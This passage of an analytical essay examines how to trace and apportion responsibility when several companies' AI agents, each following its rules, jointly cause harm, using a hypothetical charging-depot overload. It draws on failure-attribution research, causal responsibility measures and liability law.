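NIST, the US standards agency, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to promote industry-led standards and open protocols. Its cybersecurity centre has also released a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In August, NIST began a series of articles on the subject with Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026), which argues that agents need a strong identity foundation. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed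 in late October. These texts offer principles that companies don't have to follow.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices, including collecting, retaining and analysing evidence. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines an incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's policies or controls. The depot's agents took no such actions, so the overload would not count as an incident.

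### Asking a model to find the culprit

The log of a long task can contain hundreds of messages, so researchers have tried to automate failure attribution, which means using records to work out which agent, step or rule caused a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) created the standard test, a dataset called Who&When, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems of AI agents, and human annotators marked the agent and step responsible for each failure.

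The annotators looked for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. In the notation of *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and τ(i,t) is the failed run with agent i's action at step t corrected. A step is decisive if Z(τ(i,t)) = 0, and the earliest decisive step is the root cause.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a language model to search a log:

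- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops when it thinks it has found the decisive error.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then divides that half again until one step remains.

The best results were 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. Identifying the agent is easier partly because a run has far fewer agents than steps.

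Researchers improved on these figures considerably in 2026. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones. It then looks for suspicious steps, traces where each problem came from and what it affected, and compares the candidates. In one run, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. A table retrieved at step 12 listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the agent overlooked it at step 16, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

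DeFA found the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When cases and the right step in 52.7% with its best model. Newer models account for part of the gain, since the three original methods reached up to 64.1% and 37.5% when Deng and colleagues ran them with newer models.

DeFA did better still on 300 text cases from *Who&When Pro*, a successor dataset with 12,326 failures, identifying the responsible agent in 85.4% of cases and the faulty step in 80.3%. Each failure in the dataset was created by replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting one error. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that these injections leave clues. In one of the eight text systems, the agent's written reasoning almost always stops after the faulty step, so a program that picks the last step with any reasoning is right 99.7% of the time without analyzing the text. Models trained on the dataset's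 answers came to depend on this clue, but the general-purpose models that Xu and Gao tested did not. DeFA relies on general-purpose models, so its score probably reflects real analysis of the logs. Even so, a run with one injected error always has a single responsible agent, which makes it a poor guide to cases like the depot.

An engineer can use a tool that finds the right step half the time, because they can check its suggestion and try again, but the tool is not accurate enough to decide who owes the clinic $90,000. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of a failure from something that merely happened alongside it. Sardianos and colleagues would likewise treat a conclusion drawn only from a log as a hypothesis, not as evidence.

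### When no single step caused the harm

Better models would not solve the depot case, because it has no decisive error. None of the ten bookings was a mistake, and if an investigator removes any one of them, the other nine still draw 900 kW from a line that can carry 800. A method that has to return one agent and one step will still return an answer, perhaps the last booking before the breaker tripped.

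*DCFA* (2026) allows for failures with several causes. If no single correction would have prevented the failure, it selects the correction that would have reduced the failure the most. At the depot, this produces a ten-way tie because removing any one booking lowers the load by the same 100 kW.

Attribution can also depend on what each party was supposed to do. Suppose again that one agent wrongly reports that the line can carry 1,200 kW, and that the layer's job includes checking such reports. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, the decisive error is the agent's report, because it came first and correcting it would have prevented the overload. Chen and colleagues would choose the layer's missed check, because until then the system could still have recovered. Their experts often disagreed before discussing the cases. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, their agreement was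 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step.

Other researchers have stopped looking for a single culprit. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that one failure may have several plausible explanations. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides the blame for a system-wide event among all the agents' earlier actions.

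Du and Chen calculate a degree of responsibility by finding the smallest set of actions whose removal would have prevented the harm, holding certain other events fixed if necessary. Each participant in that set scores 1 divided by the total number of actions removed and events held fixed. Removing any two bookings would have brought the depot's load down to 800 kW, so each agent scores 1/2. The ten agents' scores add up to five, so they are not shares of responsibility. If the booking firm also counts as a participant, it would probably score 1, because none of the agents would have booked at that moment without its signal.

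That result points towards the layer's signal, not the missing cap. Du and Chen then ask whether a participant breached a duty on a list drawn up beforehand, and they find nobody culpable without such a breach. This test protects agents that followed the rules, but it would also clear the booking firm unless somebody had already listed a duty to limit the total, which everyone at the depot had failed to do.

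Sardianos and colleagues instead measure how much of a harm came from the combination. Let v(S) be the probability that removing a set of agents S would have prevented the harm, and let A be the set of all the agents. Their measure is

ρ = (v(A) − the sum of v for each agent alone) / v(A).

At the depot, removing all ten agents would certainly have prevented the overload, so v(A) = 1. Removing any one agent would have made no difference, so each scores 0 alone and ρ = 1, the highest possible value. If three agents had worked in a chain and any one of them could have prevented the harm, ρ would be (1 − 3)/1 = −2.

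A court could use a high value to reject the argument that nobody caused the harm because nobody's action was decisive. But the measure does not identify a faulty rule, because it would also be 1 if the ten agents had deliberately split a harmful act among themselves, which is what Sardianos and colleagues designed it to detect. They add that nobody has yet calibrated the measure, and that systems with deliberate backups can produce the same pattern.

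### Replaying the incident under a different rule

All these methods change or remove something that an agent did. To find out whether the layer's rules were a cause, an investigator has to change the rules and keep the agents the same. At the depot this would take four steps:

1. Restore the booking layer and all ten agents to their state just before 2:00 p.m.
2. Run the afternoon again without changes, several times, to confirm that the line overloads.
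3. Add a cap of 800 kW on the total and run it again, letting the agents respond to refusals.
4. Compare how often the line overloads with and without the cap.

If the line overloads every time under the old rule and never under the new one, the missing cap was a cause of the accident. The test has to let the agents respond to the new rule, because it can change their behaviour. A rule that delayed half the bookings by ten minutes would look safe if tested only on the recorded requests, but the delayed agents might book again elsewhere on the same line.

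Existing replay tools come close to this. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes software that reruns a step many times and measures how the range of outcomes changes. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, substitutes another action and lets the same agent continue. It credits any substitution that fixes the run, even if the replaced step was not the original cause of the failure. Chen and colleagues found that access to reruns raised accuracy in finding the faulty step from 30.3% to 33.3%. But these tools change an agent's actions or the information it receives, not the rules that several companies share.

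Other experiments have compared new runs under different designs. Cemri and colleagues redesigned agent systems and measured the improvement, and Microsoft researchers varied how their simulated marketplace presented search results. None of these studies replayed a recorded accident between companies with only the layer's rule changed, although the techniques for doing so mostly exist.

The hardest part is restoring the original conditions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a test environment at 24 points and then restored it. They used a fixed program in place of an AI model, and the environment's tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same saved state all matched each other, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. They differed because the saved state left out the current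 position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

A booking firm could make the same mistake in good faith. It might show a court a hundred replays that match one another but differ from what happened that afternoon. The court should ask how closely an unchanged replay matches the original record. If an agent uses a model hosted by another company, an exact match may be impossible, because the host may have changed the model since the accident. An investigator would then have to run many replays and report the uncertainty.

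Simple arithmetic is enough to assess the effect of the depot's missing cap. The layer is ordinary software with fixed rules, and a limit of 800 kW would have made it refuse two of the ten bookings. Replay is more useful when a rule's effect depends on how agents react, as in a marketplace. Even then, it can show only that a different rule would have prevented the harm. Whether the operator should have adopted that rule depends on what the operator knew and how much of a burden the rule would have been.

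### Serious-incident reports in the European Union

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. The deadlines are short, and the duty applies only when a causal link between the system and the incident is established or reasonably likely. Sardianos and colleagues point out that this rule assumes an operator controls its own logs, whereas no company holds the whole record when agents from several organisations interact.

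Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) make a similar criticism of the European Commission's draft guidance on these reports in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*. They argue that the guidance assumes a single system at fault and a single occurrence. One of their counterexamples is the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without explicit coordination. They want the guidance to cover harm from interactions between systems, and to let users, researchers and whistleblowers report incidents. Writing in January 2026, they expected the guidelines to take effect that August.

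Their criticism applies to the depot. Each developer could examine its own agent, find that it had kept to 100 kW and conclude that it had nothing to report. The booking layer applies fixed rules, so it might not count as an AI system. A broader reading of "reasonably likely" would bring in more reports, but ten developers might then file ten reports that no authority connects. It would help more if the layer operator had to file one report on the whole incident and all the companies used the same reference number. Fernández Ashman and colleagues' proposal for outside reports would also help, because the clinic may be the first to know that anyone was harmed.

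### Should the law require handoff records?

Companies have little reason to keep records voluntarily, which is the best argument for making them compulsory. A complete log provides evidence against the company that kept it, and without one the company can say that nobody knows what happened. One gap can also make everyone else's records much less useful. If the charger company kept nothing, an investigator could see that the booking firm had accepted ten bookings but not how much power the vans drew. Nobody can fill such a gap after an accident. Courts can sometimes presume facts against a party whose evidence is missing, but that does not help an engineer find the fault.

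Financial markets and aviation already keep such records. An exchange's records made the studies of the flash crash possible, and European drone traffic services have to keep records too.

Privacy is a serious objection to keeping these records. Booking records reveal when each company's vans are on the road, and a dispatcher's instructions may include the names of staff or customers. Chen and colleagues' results make the problem harder to avoid, because the agents' inputs are both the most sensitive part of a log and the part whose absence most hinders investigators.

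Companies will also object that the records contain trade secrets, such as a pricing agent's instructions. Sardianos and colleagues' proposal to publish only fingerprints partly addresses this, because competitors learn nothing from a fingerprint. A company could still destroy the original messages, but the fingerprint would show that they had existed.

The cost of keeping records depends on how much the law requires. Sardianos and colleagues would record every model call, tool use, message, delegation and change to an agent's memory, but concede that nobody has shown that this is affordable at full scale. A record of handoffs between companies would be much smaller. At the depot, it would contain the signal, ten requests, ten replies and ten orders to the chargers.

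That smaller record would be enough for most interaction failures, where the important facts are what passed between the companies and which rules applied. It would not explain why an agent misread a notice or ignored a warning. A sensible law would therefore always require the handoff record, but require companies to preserve their agents' internal logs only after an accident. It would put the heaviest duty on the layer operator, which sees all the bookings and is the only party that can document its own rules.

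Such a law would also have to set a retention period longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for the logs of high-risk systems, because courts can rule many years after the harm. Spain's Supreme Court ruled on the Überlingen collision more than twelve years after it happened. Companies could keep the fingerprints for decades at little cost, but a fingerprint can confirm that a record is genuine only if somebody still has the record.

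## Dividing responsibility among parties who each kept to the rules

Even if the depot investigation leads everyone to agree on what happened, the booking firm and the ten delivery companies may still disagree about how much of the clinic's $90,000 loss each should be responsible for.

Three well-known methods for dividing responsibility each give a different result here. To keep the arithmetic simple, each agent and the company that deployed it count as one party, as do the layer and the firm that runs it. The calculations exclude the power company and the clinic for now.

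### Would the line have tripped anyway?

Courts usually begin with the "but for" test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. They apply the test by imagining that one party had acted differently and everything else had stayed the same.

| Change | Load on the line | Does the breaker trip? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 kW | Yes |
| One agent books nothing | 900 kW | Yes |
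| The layer caps the total at 800 kW | 800 kW | No |

No agent is a cause under this test, but the missing cap is, so the whole loss points to the booking firm.

The firm could fairly object that ten agents drawing 1,000 kW must have contributed to overloading the line. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* describes the same problem in an election won 11 votes to 0. No single vote changed the result, so under the "but for" test no vote caused the victory.

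Lawyers have a broader test for such cases, Richard Wright's NESS test, which Halpern (2014) compares with his own account of causation in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*. Under this test, an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Nine bookings and a missing cap are sufficient to trip the breaker, but if any one of these ten conditions is removed, the rest are not sufficient. Every agent's booking belongs to at least one such set, so all eleven parties are causes. However, the test only determines whether each party is a cause, not how to divide the clinic's $90,000 among them.

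### How close each party came to deciding the outcome

Chockler and Halpern replace a yes-or-no answer with a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the party's conduct decisive. In an 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one voter's choice decided the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each voter on the winning side is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

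At the depot, a cap would have prevented the overload with no other change, so k = 0 for the layer and its degree of responsibility is 1/(0 + 1) = 1.

An agent's booking becomes decisive if one other agent stays away, so k = 1 and the agent's degree of responsibility is 1/2, the same score Du and Chen's method gives.

Like those scores, the eleven degrees are not shares of the loss. They add up to six, so a court could turn them into shares by dividing each by six, and the booking firm would then owe $15,000 and each delivery company $7,500. But Chockler and Halpern do not propose this, and nothing in their definition supports it.

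The measure is also a poor basis for deciding what people owe, because each agent's degree of responsibility falls as the overload gets worse. If the line could carry only 500 kW, four other agents would have to stay away before one booking mattered, and each agent's degree would fall to 1/5. That result is reasonable for a measure of how decisive each agent was.

### Sharing out a fixed total

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, always divides the whole amount. The method adds the eleven parties to the accident one at a time, in every possible order. Before joining, an agent books nothing and the layer has a cap. In each order, the method assigns the full loss to the party whose joining trips the breaker. Each party's share is the average of what it is assigned across all the orders.

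The breaker trips only once the uncapped layer and at least nine agents have joined. The shares follow in a few steps:

1. The layer is the last piece needed if at least nine agents are already there, which means that it joins tenth or eleventh. It is equally likely to have any of the eleven places, so its share is 2/11.
2. An agent is the last piece needed if it joins tenth and the layer is already there. The chance of joining tenth is 1/11. The one party still missing is then equally likely to be any of the other ten, and nine of those are agents. The agent's share is 1/11 × 9/10 = 9/110.
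3. The shares add up to one, since 2/11 + 10 × 9/110 = 1.

The booking firm would therefore owe about $16,364 and each delivery company about $7,364.

In general, let v(S) be the harm that the parties in a group S are enough to cause, and let n be the number of parties. Party i's share is the sum, over all groups S without i, of

|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The fraction is the chance that exactly the members of S join before i does.

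Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, give a reason to prefer this formula, the Shapley value. It is the only one that meets their three conditions: individual shares add up to the group's total, renaming the parties changes nothing, and a party that contributes at least as much to every group in one case as in another gets at least as large a share in the first. They also note that Ferey and Dehez applied it to lawsuits in which each wrongdoer's damage depended on what earlier ones had done, and that the results fitted some past rulings well.

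Some philosophers would reject the first condition. In 1968 David Cooper compared collective responsibility to a good stew, whose flavour comes from the combination of its ingredients and can't be divided among them. The overload at the depot also came from a combination. Cooper's point is a good one about blame, which we don't have to divide exactly, but it has less force for money, because the clinic has to bear any part of its loss that nobody else pays.

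### Why the answers differ

| Method | Booking firm | Each delivery company |
|---|---|---|
| "But for" test | A cause | Not a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 2/11, or $16,364 | 9/110, or $7,364 |

The methods differ in which situations they cover. The "but for" test changes one party's conduct in the situation that actually occurred. The degree of responsibility also takes in nearby situations in which someone else had acted differently. The Shapley value averages over every possible combination of parties, including many unlikely ones, such as a depot where only two agents have booked.

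The result of this averaging depends on how one counts the parties. If a single company owned all ten agents, there would be two parties, both indispensable, and each would owe $45,000. The booking firm's bill would nearly triple, although the load, the rules and the damage were the same. Anyone who uses the formula in a dispute must therefore first justify treating ten companies as ten parties.

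The choice of baseline, meaning what each party is assumed to have done instead, matters even more. So far, an absent agent has been one that booked nothing. Suppose instead that each company was entitled to a fair share of the line, 80 kW, and that an absent agent books that amount. A single agent that takes 100 kW is then enough to push the total to 820 kW. The uncapped layer is now the last piece needed unless it joins first, so its share is 10/11. An agent is the last piece only if it joins second, directly after the layer, so each agent's share is 1/110.

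If each company was entitled to its full 100 kW, an agent that books 100 kW has not departed from the baseline, and the booking firm bears the whole loss. If instead the firm had no duty to limit the total, the baseline is a booking layer without a cap, and the agents alone bear the loss.

| Each company was entitled to | The booking firm owed a cap | Booking firm's share | Each company's share |
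|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | $16,364 | $7,364 |
| 80 kW | Yes | $81,818 | $818 |
| 100 kW | Yes | $90,000 | $0 |
| Nothing | No | $0 | $9,000 |
| 100 kW | No | $0 | $0 |

In the last row everyone did what they were entitled to do, so there is nothing to divide and the clinic bears its own loss. The physical facts are the same in all five rows. The entitlements have to come from a contract, a regulation or a judgment about what is fair, because the formula cannot supply them.

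Between the booking firm and its customers, there is good reason to make the firm bear the whole loss, since it set the layer's limit of 100 kW per agent and they relied on it. But the clinic never agreed to that limit, and the firm could not give its customers a right to overload a line that served their neighbours. A court might therefore use one baseline for the clinic's claim and another for dividing the loss between the firm and its customers.

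### Newer methods

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies these ideas to agents whose actions have uncertain results. In one example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and will collide unless at least one of them stops. The first car has a 20% chance of failing to stop if it brakes, and the second has a 60% chance. Neither car brakes, and they crash.

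Mu and Najib measure each car's choice against the best that could have been done. If both had braked, they would still have collided with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If only the first had refused to brake, the probability would have been 0.6, and if only the second had refused, 0.2. Averaging over the two possible orders gives:

- First car: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- Second car: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

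The shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is assigned to nobody, because the cars could not have avoided that much risk. Similarly, if there had been a 10% chance that a storm would cut the clinic's power that afternoon anyway, only $81,000 of its loss would be shared out.

The first car gets the larger share because its brakes were more likely to work. That seems right for a driver who could easily have stopped, but it also gives a company that buys better brakes a larger share if neither car brakes. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found a related problem with the Shapley value, under which an agent can receive more blame after switching to a policy that makes the whole group do better. A company that expected this might choose not to improve its agent.

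Triantafyllou and colleagues compared several alternatives. One never assigns a group more blame than the harm it could have prevented by itself. At the depot, no agent could have prevented any of the harm alone, so the booking firm gets all the blame. Another alternative, the Banzhaf index, gives equal weight to every combination of the other parties. Of the 1,024 combinations, the layer makes the difference in 11 and each agent in 9, so the firm would owe about $967 and each company about $791, and the clinic would recover less than a tenth of its loss. In other cases, the index can assign more blame than there is harm.

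They also propose that nobody should receive more blame merely because their conduct is uncertain. The principle comes from criminal law, where it is better to let the guilty escape than to punish the innocent. It would be a bad rule for companies that control their own logs, because a company could limit its share of the blame by keeping poor records.

Shared layers can have thousands of users, which makes exact Shapley values difficult to calculate. The number of possible groups rises from 2,048 with eleven parties to more than a trillion with forty. *MACIE* (2025), a system for explaining the joint behaviour of AI agents, therefore estimates the values from a random sample of groups. Sampling is unnecessary for the depot because its agents are interchangeable.

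In a long chain of decisions, it also helps to know how an early action had its effect. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) separates the effect an action has through later agents' choices from the effect it has through changes in their surroundings. The layer's cheap-power signal had its whole effect through the agents' bookings. Whether that excuses the booking firm depends on how predictable the bookings were, and the firm has little excuse if it sent the signal to make agents charge.

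### Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply?

A test associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi places the loss on whoever could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost, without trying to measure each party's contribution. Gabison and Xian, who trace the test to a 1972 article by Calabresi and Melamed, apply it to the companies that supply AI agents. Users often cannot tell whether an agent has a defect, and even if they can, they may be unable to change how it works.

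Suppose the parties at the depot had these options before the accident:

| Party | Precaution | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Booking firm | Ask for the line's rating and add a cap | $2,000 |
| Clinic | Buy a backup battery for its refrigerators | $6,000 |
| Ten delivery companies | Agree on staggered charging and program it | $15,000 |
| Power company | Install a stronger line | $200,000 |

The booking firm is the cheapest avoider and would bear the full $90,000, to make it add the cap. A divided loss might not do that. Suppose there was a 10% chance of an overload while the firm's contracts lasted. With a Shapley share of $16,364, the firm's expected payment would be about $1,636, which is less than the cap costs, so a firm that cared only about money would leave the cap out. It would add the cap if it had to bear the whole loss, because its expected payment would then be $9,000.

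The test can also produce unfair results. If nobody ran a booking layer and the ten agents reacted to a public price, the clinic's battery would be the cheapest precaution. The clinic would then bear the loss, although it gained nothing from the charging. The test finds the least wasteful way to prevent accidents, but a society may reasonably decide that delivery companies should pay for the risks they impose on their neighbours, even if the neighbours could protect themselves for less.

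It also requires estimates that look much easier after an accident than before it. Gabison and Xian note that suppliers fear open-ended liability because they can't anticipate every use of their agents. They also note that contracts can redistribute the risk once the law has made clear who is initially liable. The booking firm and its customers could sign such a contract.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues from an economic analysis that AI largely fits traditional thinking about liability, disputing the common view that opaque and unpredictable models make existing rules inadequate. The depot example supports this argument, because the agents' behavior was easy to predict and the missing precaution was an ordinary software limit.

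### The argument that nobody is to blame

One can settle who pays without deciding who behaved badly. The clinic's manager may still want to know whether anybody did, and the parties at the depot could offer her this argument:

1. **Control:** people deserve blame for a harm only if they could have prevented it. No delivery company could, because the other nine bookings were enough to trip the breaker.
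2. **Foresight:** they deserve blame only if they could have seen the harm coming. Each company knew only about its own booking, and the booking firm did not know the line's rating.
3. **Fault:** they deserve blame only if they did something wrong. Every agent kept to its limit, and the layer followed its specification.
4. **Nobody else:** blaming software is pointless, and the eleven firms together are not an organisation with a will of its own.

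The argument's conclusion is that nobody deserves blame. A party is excused if it lacked any one of control, foresight or fault, so not every premise has to hold for every party. The booking firm could have refused the ninth booking, so it cannot claim that it lacked control and has to argue that it lacked foresight or fault.

### Could anyone have prevented it?

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the name "the problem of many hands" to the difficulty of finding responsible individuals when many people contribute to an outcome. The philosopher Philip Pettit later described a "problem of no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in a draft of *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call such conclusions "too quick". The published version relies on "avoidance potential", their precise version of the idea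 that one could reasonably have demanded that a person act otherwise.

Friedenberg and Halpern describe a lake with 100 fishermen, where the fish die out if at least ten people overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects ten others to overfish, and therefore does so too. Each is almost blameless individually, but the group could have saved the fish. The group's blame depends on how hard it would have been to coordinate, so the group deserves little if no two fishermen speak the same language.

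The degree of group blame is δ(N − c)/N, where δ is how much coordination would have reduced the chance of harm, c is its extra cost, and N sets how heavily cost counts as an excuse. If staggered charging would certainly have prevented the overload, then δ = 1. With c at $15,000 and N at $100,000, the ten companies' group blame is 0.85. If they had no practical way to find one another and c was $95,000, it falls to 0.05. However, the theory does not fix N, and at $20,000 the first figure would be only 0.25. The formula is useful mainly because it shows that an excuse must establish that cooperation was too costly, not merely that nobody could succeed alone.

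Other researchers ask which ways of making decisions always leave somebody responsible. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) defines a person as responsible for an outcome if they could at some point have guaranteed a different one, whatever the others did. For example, suppose a dean can either decide a question or pass it to a committee of three, and passes it on. No committee member can guarantee the result of the vote, so only the dean, who could have decided the question alone, is responsible for it.

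The booking firm resembles the dean because it left the total to ten agents, none of which could control it, but kept the power to refuse any booking. Naumov and Tao prove that if everyone can see all earlier moves, every possible outcome has someone responsible for it only if every course of events includes a moment when one party can decide the outcome alone. To ensure that someone is responsible for a *harm*, it is enough that one party can always prevent it. A layer that can refuse bookings provides such a party, which is missing when ten agents react to a public price.

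*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) shows that having agents act in turn often helps close the gap, but not always. It would not close the gap at the depot, even if the agents could see the running total as they booked. The line is full after eight bookings. If the ninth agent doesn't book, the tenth may still book and trip the breaker, so the ninth cannot guarantee safety. If the ninth does book, the line is overloaded before the tenth has a choice. When all ten book, none of them ever had a sure way to prevent the accident.

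But a company whose agent saw that the line was full and booked anyway would clearly have behaved badly, so the definition is too strict as a test of blame. We can reasonably demand that people not add to a danger they can see, even if someone else might create it without them. Braham and van Hees's condition fits this judgment better.

Removing gaps in responsibility also has a drawback. Braham and van Hees show in *Voids or Fragmentation* that, for a large class of situations, a procedure without a dictator can guarantee that somebody is responsible only if it allows different people to be responsible for different features of the outcome. Naumov and Tao find in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) that a group can rule out shared responsibility only by letting one member decide, or by choosing a member who will. If one firm at a depot always answers for the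 total, that firm also decides who may charge.

### Could anyone have foreseen it?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn from experience create a responsibility gap. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) reports his argument that the maker or operator of such a machine "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour", so the usual reasons for holding them responsible no longer apply. Mukherjee and Chang think the gap widens when agents deal with one another. They imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several others to collect material, which copy protected works on a large scale. The user never asked for the copying, and nobody can sue the agents.

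As a remedy, Mukherjee and Chang propose using the design of an AI system as evidence about the people behind it. A court would examine the system's goals, the consequences it could predict and its safeguards, then trace each of these back to somebody's decision.

Matthias's argument is weak in the depot case. The booking layer learned nothing and applied fixed rules. The agents' inner workings might have been opaque, but anyone could predict that software built to save money on electricity would buy it when it was cheap. Predicting what an agent will do in general is much easier than predicting its exact words or steps, and is often all a layer operator needs to set a limit.

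Whether a party should have foreseen a harm matters more than whether it did. Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it could expect to have, given its beliefs before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. They add that a court may use the beliefs a person ought to have had, as with a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking for a well-documented danger.

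Suppose a delivery company reasonably saw a 1% chance that all ten agents would book at once and overload the line, and otherwise expected no trouble. Its degree of blame is 0.01 × 1/2, or 0.005. The booking firm was about to send the same signal to all ten agents. If a careful operator in its place would have seen a 60% chance that the line could not handle the resulting bookings, the firm's degree of blame is 0.6 × 1, or 120 times the delivery company's. These probabilities are invented, but the gap would remain with any plausible numbers, because the firm knew about all ten agents and each company knew about only one.

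### Did anyone do wrong?

The point about fault depends on the idea that keeping to the rules proves good conduct. That is a fair defence for the delivery companies, which played no part in making the rules and had no reason to distrust them. It does not work for the firm that wrote the rules, because following them cannot show that the firm wrote them carefully.

The argument that nobody is to blame therefore fails for the depot as described, if the firm could have learned the line's rating by asking. If the firm had asked and the power company had given it an outdated figure of 1,200 kW, the firm would have an excellent excuse, and the power company would have to answer the manager's question instead. If lightning had damaged the line an hour earlier and nobody could yet have known, nobody would be to blame.

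### Responsibility without fault

For cases where the argument does hold, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2016) proposed a different kind of responsibility, *faultless responsibility*. It applies to networks of people, programs and mixed teams that together do something good or bad, even though no single contribution was good or bad by itself. Floridi would by default hold everyone whose contribution mattered fully responsible, whatever they intended, much as strict liability does in law. The aim is to give each contributor a reason to improve the network, not to punish anyone.

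Holding every party fully responsible suits the duty to explain and repair better than it suits blame. If all eleven firms had to answer for the overload, the delivery companies would have a reason to ask about the line's rating before they signed up, and the booking firm's customers would press it for a cap. But it is harsh to hold a dispatcher who only wanted the vans ready by evening fully responsible for the clinic's medicine. Each party may also wait for somebody else to act. Jiang and Naumov describe two factories whose waste kills a river's fish only if both pollute, so each can blame the other even though either could have saved the fish.

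Floridi's default would have to be replaced by some ranking of who should act first. At the depot, the parties can be ranked by their ability to add a cap.

### Overlaps instead of gaps

Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, think it is a mistake to search for one responsible party. Companies design, deploy and use complex technology together, and they keep changing it after release. Many parties therefore control part of the technology, but none controls all of it. On this view, several parties are partly responsible in a typical case, even though a search for a single culprit finds none.

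They also define a gap more carefully than most writers do. A gap exists only if liability fails to match moral responsibility, so there is no gap when lightning strikes a person and nobody is liable. A mismatch can arise because nobody is liable or because the law holds the wrong party liable, such as the human operator who happened to be nearest. It can also arise when several parties blame one another until all of them escape liability, or when they choose whichever of several competing legal regimes suits them.

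Custers and colleagues would base responsibility on fault, the ability to prevent harm, or benefit from the activity. Each party's liability would be proportional to its control, not joint and several. They also separate a duty to report a danger from a duty to remove it. An engineer who notices a risk that only another department can fix should still have to tell that department.

Applied to the depot, this produces a fuller picture than any of the formulas:

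- The booking firm could have capped the total.
- The power company could have told the firm what the line could carry, although it had no power over the bookings.
- A delivery company whose staff had seen the lights dim on other cheap afternoons could have reported it.
- All ten companies profited from the cheap power, which is a reason for them to contribute even without fault.

The reply is persuasive for the depot, but Custers and colleagues argue from how technology develops, not from a count of cases, so they have not shown that overlaps are more common than gaps. They concede that some gaps will remain, especially with highly autonomous systems, and that wider liability may discourage innovation.

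Proportional liability also needs a measure of control, which Custers and colleagues leave courts to work out case by case. A judge trying to quantify each party's control at the depot would soon have to choose among the same baselines as before.

Their main practical proposal is to presume everyone involved is liable unless they can prove they had no control at all. That would spare the clinic from having to reconstruct eleven firms' decisions. They saw the European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof for victims, as a step in this direction, but the Commission has since withdrawn it. A lawyer quoted in Financier Worldwide's *Risks and responsibilities* expects that often neither side will be able to prove how an AI system caused a harm, and that whichever side has the burden of proof will then probably lose.

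## What current law asks of operators, developers and deployers

The clinic's chance of recovering its $90,000 depends partly on where the depot is. In the United States, the clinic would mostly have to rely on negligence law, which judges have developed case by case. In the European Union, a stricter law on defective products takes effect on 9 December 2026, but it does not cover the kind of loss the clinic suffered.

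No court appears to have ruled on a case in which agents from several companies worked correctly but caused harm through a shared layer. The best-known American AI lawsuits each concern one company's system. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* lists a dozen claims that ChatGPT contributed to deaths or other harm, as well as patients' claims that health insurers' AI systems wrongly denied them care. Any account of how a court would treat the depot is therefore a prediction from older cases.

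### The booking firm and negligence

To win a negligence claim against the booking firm, the clinic would have to prove duty, breach, causation and foreseeability. The firm would not have the immunity that protects US stock exchanges when they act as regulators.

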